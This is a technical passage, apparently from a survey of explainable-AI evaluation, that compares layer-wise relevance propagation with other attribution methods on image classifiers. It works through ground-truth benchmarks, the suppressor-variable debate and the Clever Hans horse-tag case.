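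The car classifier from the discussion of AOPC shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. It gives 3 points if at least one of two headlights is visible and 1 point for the number plate, so an intact picture scores 4. One explanation marks a single headlight and another marks the plate. Removing the headlight leaves the score at 4, while removing the plate lowers it to 3, so the plate explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the headlight gives a score of 3, while keeping only the plate gives 1, so the headlight explanation does better on sufficiency. Both results are correct, and neither involves an unnatural image.

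Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *DeepFaith*. In one of their images, two measures, including the region-replacement test behind AOPC, give conflicting results for the same four maps. They then express ten measures in one framework and prove that a single map is optimal under all ten if some map gives the best possible correlation for every collection of removed sets. Their proof implies that such a map must give a higher total score to the set whose removal causes the larger fall.

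No map of the car classifier can do this. Removing the plate lowers the classifier's output more than removing one headlight does, so the plate must have the higher score. But removing both headlights lowers the output by 3 points, while removing one headlight and the plate lowers it by only 1, so the second headlight must have a higher score than the plate. The theorem holds, but its condition fails when two inputs can substitute for each other, as they often can in photographs.

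Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone testing an explanation must justify three choices by how the explanation will be used: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. A developer who wants to know whether covering a region would change the classification needs a test of comprehensiveness, while one who wants to know whether that region alone would produce the classification needs a test of sufficiency.

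### Choosing the rules with the test that certifies them

LRP users can also pick different rules for different layers. If they pick the rules that score best on a removal test, the same test on the same data is no longer an independent check of those rules. LRP's score is then the best of several, and part of its lead may come from luck or from rules that suit one method of replacing pixels.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, though with gene activity instead of images. They masked genes in both orders and used the difference $L - M$ to choose among LRP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout. LRP scored highest on all three transformers tested, and they then used the same measure to select the best LRP rules for each network. On one network, the two main LRP variants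 scored 1.283 and 1.198, while integrated gradients scored 1.160. On the other two, both variants were far ahead, so selecting the rules this way cannot explain LRP's lead there. On the first network, however, the two variants differ by more than the weaker one differs from integrated gradients.

*MambaLIFT* fixed its configuration on calibration images before the final test, so the settings could not score well just by happening to suit the test images. Separate images do not help, however, if the rules suit the way pixels are replaced rather than the network, because both sets use the same replacement. Repeating the test with blurred patches, as the researchers did with the maps and settings unchanged, is therefore a more demanding check.

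## Images in which the relevant pixels are known

Every removal test damages the picture, so researchers have to separate the effect of the lost information from the effect of the damage. They can also leave the picture intact and design a test in which at least part of the correct heatmap is known in advance. There are two ways to do this, and only one gives certainty about the correct heatmap.

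An experimenter can cut every connection between a region of the image and the output. No change to that region can then affect the output, so any relevance the map assigns to it is an error. Another option is to build images in which a single object contains the information needed to answer. A network that answers correctly has presumably used that object, but it may have used a shadow or some other regularity that nobody noticed. If a map marks something else, the map may be wrong, or it may be right about a network that works in an unexpected way, like the aeroplane classifier that seemed to rely on blue sky.

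### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR is a collection of computer-rendered scenes with questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used its generator to make 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. The rendering software records which pixels belong to which object, so each of the 39,761 questions about a single object comes with an exact mask of that object. Several questions share a scene, so the correct map can change while the picture stays the same, which is not possible with photographs of one centred object.

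The network is a Relation Network with 12 layers. It combines a small convolutional network with a language network that encodes the question, and it chooses among 28 answers. It got 98.2% of the simple questions right, and the researchers evaluated only the maps for correct answers. Let $G$ be the mask, $K$ the number of pixels in it, and $T_K$ the $K$ pixels with the highest scores. The two measures are

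$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Suppose the mask covers two pixels, with scores of 6 and 1, and the two pixels outside it score 2 and 1. Mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest scores are 6 and 2, and only the 6 lies in the mask, so rank accuracy is 1/2.

The table gives averages for the simple questions. In the last column, relevance on any object counts as correct, not just relevance on the object in the question.

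| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with a special first-layer rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
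| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP, whose special first-layer rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, scored highest on both measures for the target object. The maps must depend on the question to score this well. In a scene with five equally large objects, a map that marked them all equally would have a mass accuracy of 1 for all objects (last column) but only 0.2 for the target (first column). LRP's averages of 0.96 for all objects and 0.85 for the target imply that about nine tenths of the relevance on objects fell on the target.

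LRP also scored highest on harder questions that involve several objects. The strictest mask for these questions contains only the objects that the question singles out, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left from the grey cube?" Excluding counting questions, which the network answered less reliably, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and a rank accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.67 and 0.49 for integrated gradients.

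The table shows every method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same questions they used for the comparison. They acknowledge this and add that an ideal method would need no tuning. The settings can make a large difference. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27 with a black baseline instead of the average colour. LRP-epsilon in every layer did "very poorly", so the top score applies to z-plus, not to LRP in general. Composite LRP, which made maps of photographs more class-specific, at best matched z-plus here.

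The researchers also tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour scores into one, and squaring the scores gave the best mass accuracy. But in the four-pixel example, squaring raises mass accuracy from 0.70 to 37/42, or 0.88, without changing the order of the pixels. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the network's output score was assigned to the object. Rank accuracy avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the pixels, and LRP also has the highest rank accuracy.

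Some of the gaps reflect the size of the objects. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, the mass accuracy of sensitivity analysis rose to 0.82, not far below LRP's 0.91, and the rank accuracy of Grad-CAM rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Grad-CAM's coarse maps easily spill over the edges of a small object, which partly explains why these results conflict with the weight-randomisation test, in which Grad-CAM did well and Guided Backpropagation badly. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the randomisation test, which they suspect is too remote from the actual prediction to rank methods.

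All of this assumes that the network used the object in the question. The researchers acknowledge that it could have inferred a shape from a shadow, which the masks leave out. They checked this with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. LRP's scores hardly changed (0.87 and 0.73), and they conclude that the network mainly uses the target. But this check relies on the same maps that are being tested. Recolouring the other objects and measuring whether the answer's score changed would have tested the network directly.

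### Maps that follow the question but not the answer

LRP's success seems to contradict the finding that z-plus maps barely change with the class. Arras and colleagues suggested that relevance might converge only in networks with very many layers. To check this, Sixt and Landgraf trained their own Relation Network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 93.3% for the original. For 1,000 cases, they compared the z-plus map for the correct answer with a map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with a map for a different question.

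They scaled the maps to run from 0 to 1 and measured the absolute differences between them. The maps were very similar overall in both comparisons, probably because most of a scene is empty background. But changing the question almost completely changed about ten times as many pixels as changing the answer did. In the example maps, too, a new question moved the highlight to other regions, while a new answer left the map looking the same.

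The network's design explains the difference. The convolutions reduce the scene to a grid of 8 × 8 positions. The network forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions, attaches the encoded question to each pair, and passes each pair through four dense layers. It adds up the results, and three more dense layers turn the sum into scores for the answers. During training, the question encoding and the image features adapt to each other, so pairs that include the object the question asks about produce stronger activations and receive more relevance. The question therefore shapes the map through the activations. The answer can influence the map only through the relevance that starts at the output and passes back through the dense layers, where z-plus maps converge.

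Suppose a scene contains a red sphere and a blue cube, and the question is about the shape of the red object. Pairs with the red object contribute 6 to a unit for "round" and 2 to a unit for "angular", and pairs with the blue object contribute 1 to each. If "sphere" takes its score from the first unit and "cube" from the second, the red object gets 6/7 of the relevance (86%) in the map for "sphere" and 2/3 (67%) in the map for "cube". The red object gets the most relevance in both maps, and more mixing in the layers above would bring the two percentages closer together. A question about the blue object would strengthen the blue pairs and move the highlight there. CLEVR-XAI scores only the map for the answer that the network gave, so a map that depends on the question but not on the answer can still get an excellent score.

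The unchanged map may still mark the right location. The scores for "sphere" and "cube" presumably both depend on the red object, which counts for one answer and against the other. A z-plus map can mark the right object for both answers but cannot show which one it supports. Sixt and Landgraf infer a more serious consequence from the convergence. If someone retrained the last layers for a new task, the map would stay the same, so it couldn't explain the new network. They did not retrain a network to test this.

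### Cells that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test in which some of the ground truth is certain. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, each of which the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each photograph went through the convolutions separately and had its own copy of the classification layers, so no pixel could affect the class scores of another cell. They measured mass accuracy as the share of positive relevance that fell inside the cell being explained. A uniform map scores 0.25. Two opposite cells show the same class, so the test can detect methods that mark everything resembling the class, whether or not the output depends on it.

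The 2022 study used VGG11 and ResNet18 and did not test LRP. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added LRP and five more networks: VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. Their main version of LRP used LRP-epsilon with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions and the special rule in the first layer. This version scored almost perfectly on the disconnected grids, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, so it marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score.

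LRP could hardly have failed, because no connection led to the other cells. The test also doesn't show whether the map marks the right pixels inside the correct cell. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

Even the near-perfect result depends on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer that adds up the activations of the disconnected cells twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and passes both totals to the classifier. The totals cancel, so the network's output does not change. Suppose the connected cell contributes 2 and the disconnected cells add up to 6. The output is 2 + 6 − 6 = 2. Z-plus ignores the −6 and divides the output in the ratio 2 to 6, so 1.5 of the 2 units of relevance go to cells that cannot affect the output. LRP-0 gives those cells 6 − 6 = 0.

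In the altered VGG19, nearly all the relevance went to the disconnected cells. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the same weakness more generally, noting that certain LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that the function does not depend on. Training is unlikely to produce a layer like the altered one, but milder cancellation was enough to make z-plus rank the inputs of the two-input network in the wrong order.

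Rao and colleagues also ran the grid test without cutting any connections, a version called the grid pointing game. The network processes the whole grid at once. The test again relies on the assumption that the map for a class should mark the cell showing that class, but this assumption can fail. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering either dog changed the score for the first breed. A map that marked only the first dog would get a perfect result on the test but would be incomplete.

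In this version, LRP was the only method based on backward passes that did well at the pixel level, and it scored highly at every depth of all seven networks. These included GoogLeNet, for which there is little other direct evidence. In the pointing game on everyday scenes, by contrast, LRP with an unnamed rule did worse than sensitivity analysis on GoogLeNet.

The choice of rule again made a large difference. Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus in the convolutions with the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions more as $\gamma$ grows. On VGG19 and ResNet152, LRP located the right cell poorly for values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 and well for larger ones. Rao and colleagues explain that a rule that uses only positive contributions keeps the signs of the relevance it receives from the layer above, so the last layers largely determine which cell gets positive relevance. Good results on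 the grid test therefore mainly reflect the coarse map that composite LRP starts from, and the test can miss the loss of class information in lower layers.

At the level of pixels, gradient times input gave maps of VGG19 that looked like noise, spread almost evenly over all four cells. But after smoothing with a window 129 pixels wide, the positive scores gathered in the correct cell. LRP-0 should give the same maps for this network, so its speckle can also contain an object's location in a form viewers cannot see. Smoothing did not consistently help on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, and they found the same result on a version of VGG19 that includes it.

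*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used a stricter version of the grid pointing game, in which only pixels certified as important count. It compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-152 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. LRP and RISE had the best overall balance between this score, the stability of the maps and the results of a deletion test.

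### Rendered birds with missing parts

Researchers can measure what a network uses, instead of guessing, by changing pictures in ways that keep them natural. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird again without its beak. In half of the 50,000 training images, the birds had a random number of parts removed, so the network was also trained on birds without beaks. The fall in the class score when the beak is removed then measures the beak's causal importance relative to having no beak.

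For each of 500 test images, they ranked the five parts by their total relevance and by the fall in the score, and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two. Their published score is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

where $N$ is the number of images, so 0.5 means no relationship on average. The table converts the scores back into average correlations.

| Correlation with causal importance | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
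|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | not tested | not tested | 0.48 |

Gradient times input was little better than guessing. The same should hold for LRP-0 on VGG16 and ResNet-50, under the bias and pooling rules that make the two methods equal. The only method tested as LRP was Chefer and colleagues' adaptation to vision transformers. Integrated gradients did not beat it in any comparison on ViT-B/16, but RISE ranked the parts better. The study did not test z-plus or composite LRP on a convolutional network, so it does not show how well the usual versions of LRP would do.

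The falls in the score are real effects, but they come from removing one part at a time, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge treats the parts as if the network processed each separately. The parts allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 combinations, and only 50 of them are species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. The other parts can then be redundant, like the second headlight of the car.

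Another of their measures allows for this by considering every set of parts that would be enough to identify the species. A network with almost perfect accuracy must have used at least one of these sets, but nobody knows which, so the measure compares the parts the map marks with the set that matches them best. LRP covered 91% of that set on average, and gradient times input covered 74% on the same network.

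The researchers also used the birds to test for class-insensitivity. They chose two wrong species that shared different pairs of parts with the bird in the picture, say the beak and feet for one and the tail and wings for the other. The beak and feet should get more relevance in the first species' map than in the second's, and the tail and wings should get less. The researchers kept only images for which the network's scores confirmed this pattern. LRP passed 95% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

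Even so, a small difference in the right direction is enough to pass. The z-plus maps of the two-input network would also pass if both were scaled to the same total, even though the map for $f$ ranks the wrong input first.

### Planted watermarks

By adding a watermark, researchers can control both what an image contains and whether the watermark helps a network predict the class. *Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained in three settings: with the watermark confounded with the class, with it balanced across the classes, and with no watermarks. It then makes maps for test images with and without the watermark. The methods include LRP-epsilon, the alpha-beta rule, deconvolution, integrated gradients and two baselines that do not use the network. A parallel experiment varies the lightness of the images.

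If a map reflected just what helps with the task, it should highlight the watermark only for networks from the confounded setting. The paper's full title states its conclusion that salience, "not task-informativeness", drives explanations, meaning that how strongly a feature stands out in the picture matters more than whether it helps to predict the class.

A bright watermark in a heatmap is therefore not proof that the network learned a shortcut. The map may still be faithful, because a strong pattern laid over a picture can change many activations, even in a network with no reason to use the watermark. Removing the watermark and measuring the class score would show whether the network responds to it.

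The same caution applies when a map confirms what the researchers expected. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a classifier learned to use a watermark to tell smiling from non-smiling faces. In individual examples, the LRP maps mark the watermark, and in one picture of a person who is not smiling they also mark the mouth. Comparing these maps with maps of the same pictures from a network trained without the link between watermark and class would show how much of the highlighting came from what the classifier had learned.

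## Inputs a model uses only to cancel noise

A network can also respond to a watermark without treating it as evidence for any class. If lettering covers part of an animal and part of the background, the network can use the lettering on the background to correct for its effect on the animal's brightness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A model that subtracts the normal blood pressure for the patient's age will predict the disease better, although age alone does not help predict it.

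Age is then a suppressor, an input that has no statistical association with the label but improves predictions in combination with other inputs. In a photograph, a patch of background that shows how bright the light was could also be a suppressor. Researchers disagree about whether a relevance map should give such an input a score.

### Subtracting a distractor

Let the label be a signal $s$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $d$ be a distractor that varies independently of it, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The model receives two inputs and subtracts one from the other:

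$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

This model is always right. If $d$ is normally distributed, the best classifier that sees only $x_1$ is right 63% of the time, and one that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance.

With $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. LRP-0, which here equals gradient times input, gives the scores (4, −3). Input $x_2$ gets a large score although it carries no information about $s$ on its own. But setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 4.

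### The argument for a score of zero

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues argued that explanation methods should at least work on linear models, which are the simplest neural networks. They considered a map like (4, −3) wrong because it mixes the signal with the distractor. Their remedy builds on an earlier method called Pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is $s$, so the pattern, after scaling, is $a = (1, 0)$.

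PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend this idea to deep networks by estimating such a pattern for every unit from the training data. PatternNet passes the patterns back through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution passes back each weight multiplied by its pattern entry, which gives (1, 0) in the example.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) connects PatternAttribution to deep Taylor decomposition, which needs a root point where the output is zero. LRP-0 corresponds to the root (0, 0), while PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor, here (3, 3). Both points are valid roots, but using the distractor leaves only the signal to explain.

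They also analysed a more general version of the example, in which both inputs contain noise with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weights of the best linear classifier then have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

For $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's. In other cases it is more than twice as large, so keeping only the highest scores does not filter out the suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Pattern and a few other methods that use the statistics of the training data gave it zero.

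Haufe and colleagues list LRP among the methods that fail, arguing that its scores reduce to the weights of a linear model. LRP-0 scores are in fact the weights multiplied by the inputs, but the suppressor still gets a non-zero score unless its value is zero. As the table shows, the z-plus rule instead gives the suppressor a score of zero when $d = 3$ and the whole output when $d = -3$.

| Scores for (x₁, x₂), with s = 1 | d = 3, input (4, 3) | d = −3, input (−2, −3) |
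|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LRP-0 | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fall in f when the input becomes zero | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) |
| Fall in f when the input becomes d | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Haufe and colleagues object to scoring suppressors because people may misread the resulting map. They propose that a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. If a method lacks this property, a doctor might reject a sound model because the map highlights tissue unrelated to the disease. Someone auditing a hiring model might see a high score for sex and conclude that the model treats sex as a sign of ability, when it may only be removing the influence of sex from another input.

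### The argument for scoring the suppressor

The opposing argument is that the model uses $x_2$, because its formula is $x_1 - x_2$ and it fails without $x_2$. The LRP-0 scores also exactly match the effects of setting each input to zero, so LRP-0 is perfectly faithful here by the definition used for the earlier tests. A developer who removed $x_2$ because a map gave it a score of zero would break the classifier.

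Removal tests give the same result. Setting $x_2$ to zero throughout the data raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 9, while setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 10. Wilming and colleagues derive a similar result for a simple form of pixel flipping, the kind of test behind AOPC. They consider this a flaw in the test, but it is one only if the test is supposed to measure association with the label.

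A parallel dispute concerns Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Computing them requires filling in values for the inputs not yet added. Wilming and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues, who argued in 2020 for drawing these values without regard to the inputs already present. In the example this gives (4, −3), the same as LRP-0. If the missing values have to fit the known ones, the scores are about (0.71, 0.29). The suppressor still gets a share because $s$ is uncertain given only $x_1 = 4$, and adding $x_2 = 3$ determines it.

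### Changing the input and changing the world

The model uses $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is not associated with the label. One side is asking about the use, and the other about the association. Causal importance measures whether the model uses an input, because it changes that input and holds the others fixed.

"Changing $x_2$" can mean changing the distractor $d$, which shifts both inputs, or editing only the second number, and the two are easy to confuse. Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output of a model like this one, which is true if the distractor itself changes. If $d$ rises from 3 to 5, the input becomes (6, 5) and the output stays at 1. But if someone edits only the second number, the input becomes (4, 5) and the output falls to −1, which reverses the classification. With a photograph, the first change is like retaking the picture in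 stronger light, and the second, which is the kind removal tests make, is like brightening the background in an image editor.

The two sides disagree less under some choices of replacement. Replacing $x_1$ with the distractor's value, 3, lowers the output by 1, while replacing $x_2$ with 3 leaves it unchanged. PatternAttribution's map therefore also correctly shows causal importance, relative to an image with the signal removed and the noise left in. But making such an image requires knowing which part is noise, and that can't be learned from the model alone.

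In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues now accept that an explanation can legitimately answer different questions. They write that a developer may want to find every input the model uses, while a doctor may want to rule out inputs with no biological relevance, and that no single explanation can serve both. They add that a map of the inputs a model uses does not show why it uses them. This is a fair criticism of faithful maps. If a map marks the sky in an aeroplane photograph, and recolouring the sky lowers the score, the classifier may treat sky as evidence for aeroplanes or may use it to correct for the light.

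### When no single input is informative

Association with the label is harder to define for non-linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two signals and three inputs:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is positive if $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The function $f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ removes the distractor, so its sign always matches the label. Input $x_3$ is meant to be the suppressor, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label too, because the sign of one signal alone carries no information about it. Under a literal reading of the statistical association property, none of the three inputs could be given a score.

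One could instead call an input informative if it adds information to the others, but then suppressors would qualify too. $x_3$ differs from $x_1$ and $x_2$ in how the data arose, since it contains neither signal. Researchers know this about data they generate, but usually not about a collection of photographs.

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input by a linear function. It then replaces each of the function's weights with the covariance between the corresponding feature and the function's output, computed over nearby training examples. They use this output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

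In their example, $x_3$ gets a score of exactly zero, although it can decide the classification. With $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 3$, the output is 2, and setting $x_3$ to zero changes it to −4. The exact zero also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The proof uses covariances that hold for the data as a whole. If the two signals have a variance of 1 and nearby examples receive Gaussian weights of width $h$, the covariance is

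$$\frac{w_3}{1 + h^2} \times \text{the variance of } x_3 \text{ in the neighbourhood}$$

A tenth of the suppressor's original weight remains at a width of 3, and half remains at a width of 1. A linear approximation of a strongly curved function is accurate only in a small neighbourhood, where most of the suppressor's weight remains.

### Shapes on a noisy background

The group's first benchmark had 64 inputs and a linear task, and most methods marked the suppressors. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used images of 64 × 64 pixels and asked classifiers to tell a T-shaped figure from an L-shaped one or recognise a combination of the two. They made 40,000 images for each of twelve settings, combining four tasks with three backgrounds: independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. They tested 16 methods on a linear model, a network of dense layers and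 a small convolutional network.

Smoothing the noise creates suppressors because it gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same noise. If one pixel lies on the figure and its neighbour lies just outside it, they behave like $x_1$ and $x_2$. The linear model's accuracy suggests that it subtracted one from the other. It was right 89.7% of the time with independent noise and 100.0% with smoothed noise, even though the figure was fainter there.

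The benchmark counts relevance on the figure as correct and relevance on the background as a false positive. In most settings, the methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The researchers could not name a best method, and LRP, one of the four in their main comparison, did not stand out. On two of the non-linear tasks with smoothed noise, an edge detector beat nearly all the methods.

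The maps may be just as faithful despite their lower scores, because a faithful map must mark background pixels if the classifier subtracts them. Smoothing had its clearest effect when the figure could appear anywhere and in any orientation, but in that case the figure's share of the image mixture also fell from 0.575 with independent noise to 0.375 with smoothed noise. A fainter figure may attract less relevance for that reason alone.

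PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but worse on most of the non-linear ones, especially when the figure moved. They did best on the task in which both figures were always present in the same places. This suggests they had learned the average pattern in the data, which helps only if the pattern stays in the same place. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on this benchmark, after they had tuned the settings on validation images from the same generator, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs because they have no such generator.

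The linear result can therefore also occur in deep networks. In any ReLU network, LRP-0 assigns non-zero relevance to a suppressor if the suppressor's value is not zero and the output has a non-zero slope with respect to it. These benchmarks used small networks and mostly artificial images, so it is unknown how much of the relevance in a GoogLeNet heatmap comes from cancelling noise.

### Watermarks that carry no information

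*Feature salience* tested for suppression using watermarks in photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each class had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class and the network could benefit from subtracting it. If the maps mainly reflected suppression, they should assign the watermark much more relevance for networks trained in the balanced setting than for networks trained without watermarks.

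Instead, networks trained without watermarks gave them the most relevance. Across all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average relevance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was not. The watermark's presence explained 67% of the variation in this ratio for LRP-epsilon and 54% for the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 3% for either rule.

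The networks themselves differed more than that. Accuracy here is how often a random dog picture scores higher for "dog" than a random cat picture. It fell from 92% to 79% on balanced test images for the confounded networks and stayed at 89% for the balanced networks. The networks trained without watermarks dropped from 90% to 87%, so watermarks did affect them, and some of the relevance their heatmaps gave to watermarks may be faithful.

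The measure uses the absolute size of the scores, so it may also have hidden a difference between the settings. In the two-input example, the scores 4 and −3 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 7. A network that cancels a watermark could likewise produce large scores of opposite sign, which this measure could not distinguish from large scores that all favour "dog".

The researchers then inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white instead of black, and trained new networks, which did equally well. With LRP-epsilon, the watermarked area received less relative relevance when the light-coloured watermark was present, while with the alpha-beta rule it still received more. They conclude that LRP-epsilon is highly sensitive to raw pixel values. This is because LRP-epsilon is close to gradient times input, which gives an input of zero a score of zero. The scores are therefore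 in effect measured relative to black under the first encoding and white under the second, and a light watermark differs much more from black.

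## The horse classifier that relied on a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007, a data set of 9,963 photographs of objects from 20 classes, accidentally includes the best-known watermark in research on relevance maps. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small source tag at the bottom or bottom left, from an online collection of horse photographs. The data set was used as a benchmark for almost a decade before researchers noticed, using LRP maps in 2016, that the tag could identify horse pictures. Three years later, some of the same researchers reported the effect of removing the tag from a horse picture and adding it to a picture of a car.

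### From the map to the edited picture

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared CaffeNet fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier describes many small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges and summarises these descriptions in one long vector. It then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class, and predicts that a class is present if its sum is positive. The researchers extended LRP to this classifier by using LRP-epsilon to pass relevance from the vector to the patches, then spreading each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

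They measured performance by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, CaffeNet scored about 72% and the Fisher vector classifier about 60%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, but CaffeNet's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map put almost all its relevance on the corner with the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one picture, the Fisher vector map changed completely and CaffeNet's map hardly changed. The researchers predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do considerably worse without the tag.

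Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported the effect on the classification itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

| Fisher vector classifier's answer | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | Horse | Not a horse |
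| Sports car on a meadow | Horse | Not a horse |

In both pictures, the tag alone determined whether the score for "horse" was above or below the threshold. Removing the tag from a horse picture barely changed CaffeNet's decision.

The edits changed only the tag, so the tag caused the change in the score. The heatmap alone could not have shown that the classifier relied on the tag, because the tag might have attracted relevance just by standing out, as planted watermarks did in the heatmaps of networks trained without them.

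Each edit also makes up for a weakness in the other. Cutting out the tag could have damaged the picture, but CaffeNet still recognised the horse. Pasting the tag onto the car picture made the picture less natural, but an unnatural picture gives a classifier no obvious reason to answer "horse" in particular. Pasting in other lettering of the same size would show whether the classifier responds to this tag or to any small text.

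In the 2019 study, the Fisher vector classifier also found a larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because the tagged pictures come from one website and may have other things in common.

Even so, the heatmap exposed a tag that nobody had suspected. Anyone can test a tag by editing it once they suspect it, but finding this one by trying edits all over thousands of photographs would have taken far longer than looking at a few heatmaps.

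### Sorting hundreds of maps

Only a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, so someone who looks at five randomly chosen horse maps has a 33% chance of seeing none with a tag. If a shortcut appears in one picture in a hundred, someone who looks at a hundred maps still has a 37% chance of missing it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticises studies that show people only pictures containing the fault, because these studies assume that somebody has already selected the right pictures.

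In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to help with the selection. It sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Make an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Use the links to work out how many separate groups there are.
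5. Look at examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$ with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and a diagonal matrix $D$ that holds the number of links of each map. In its simplest form, the method computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

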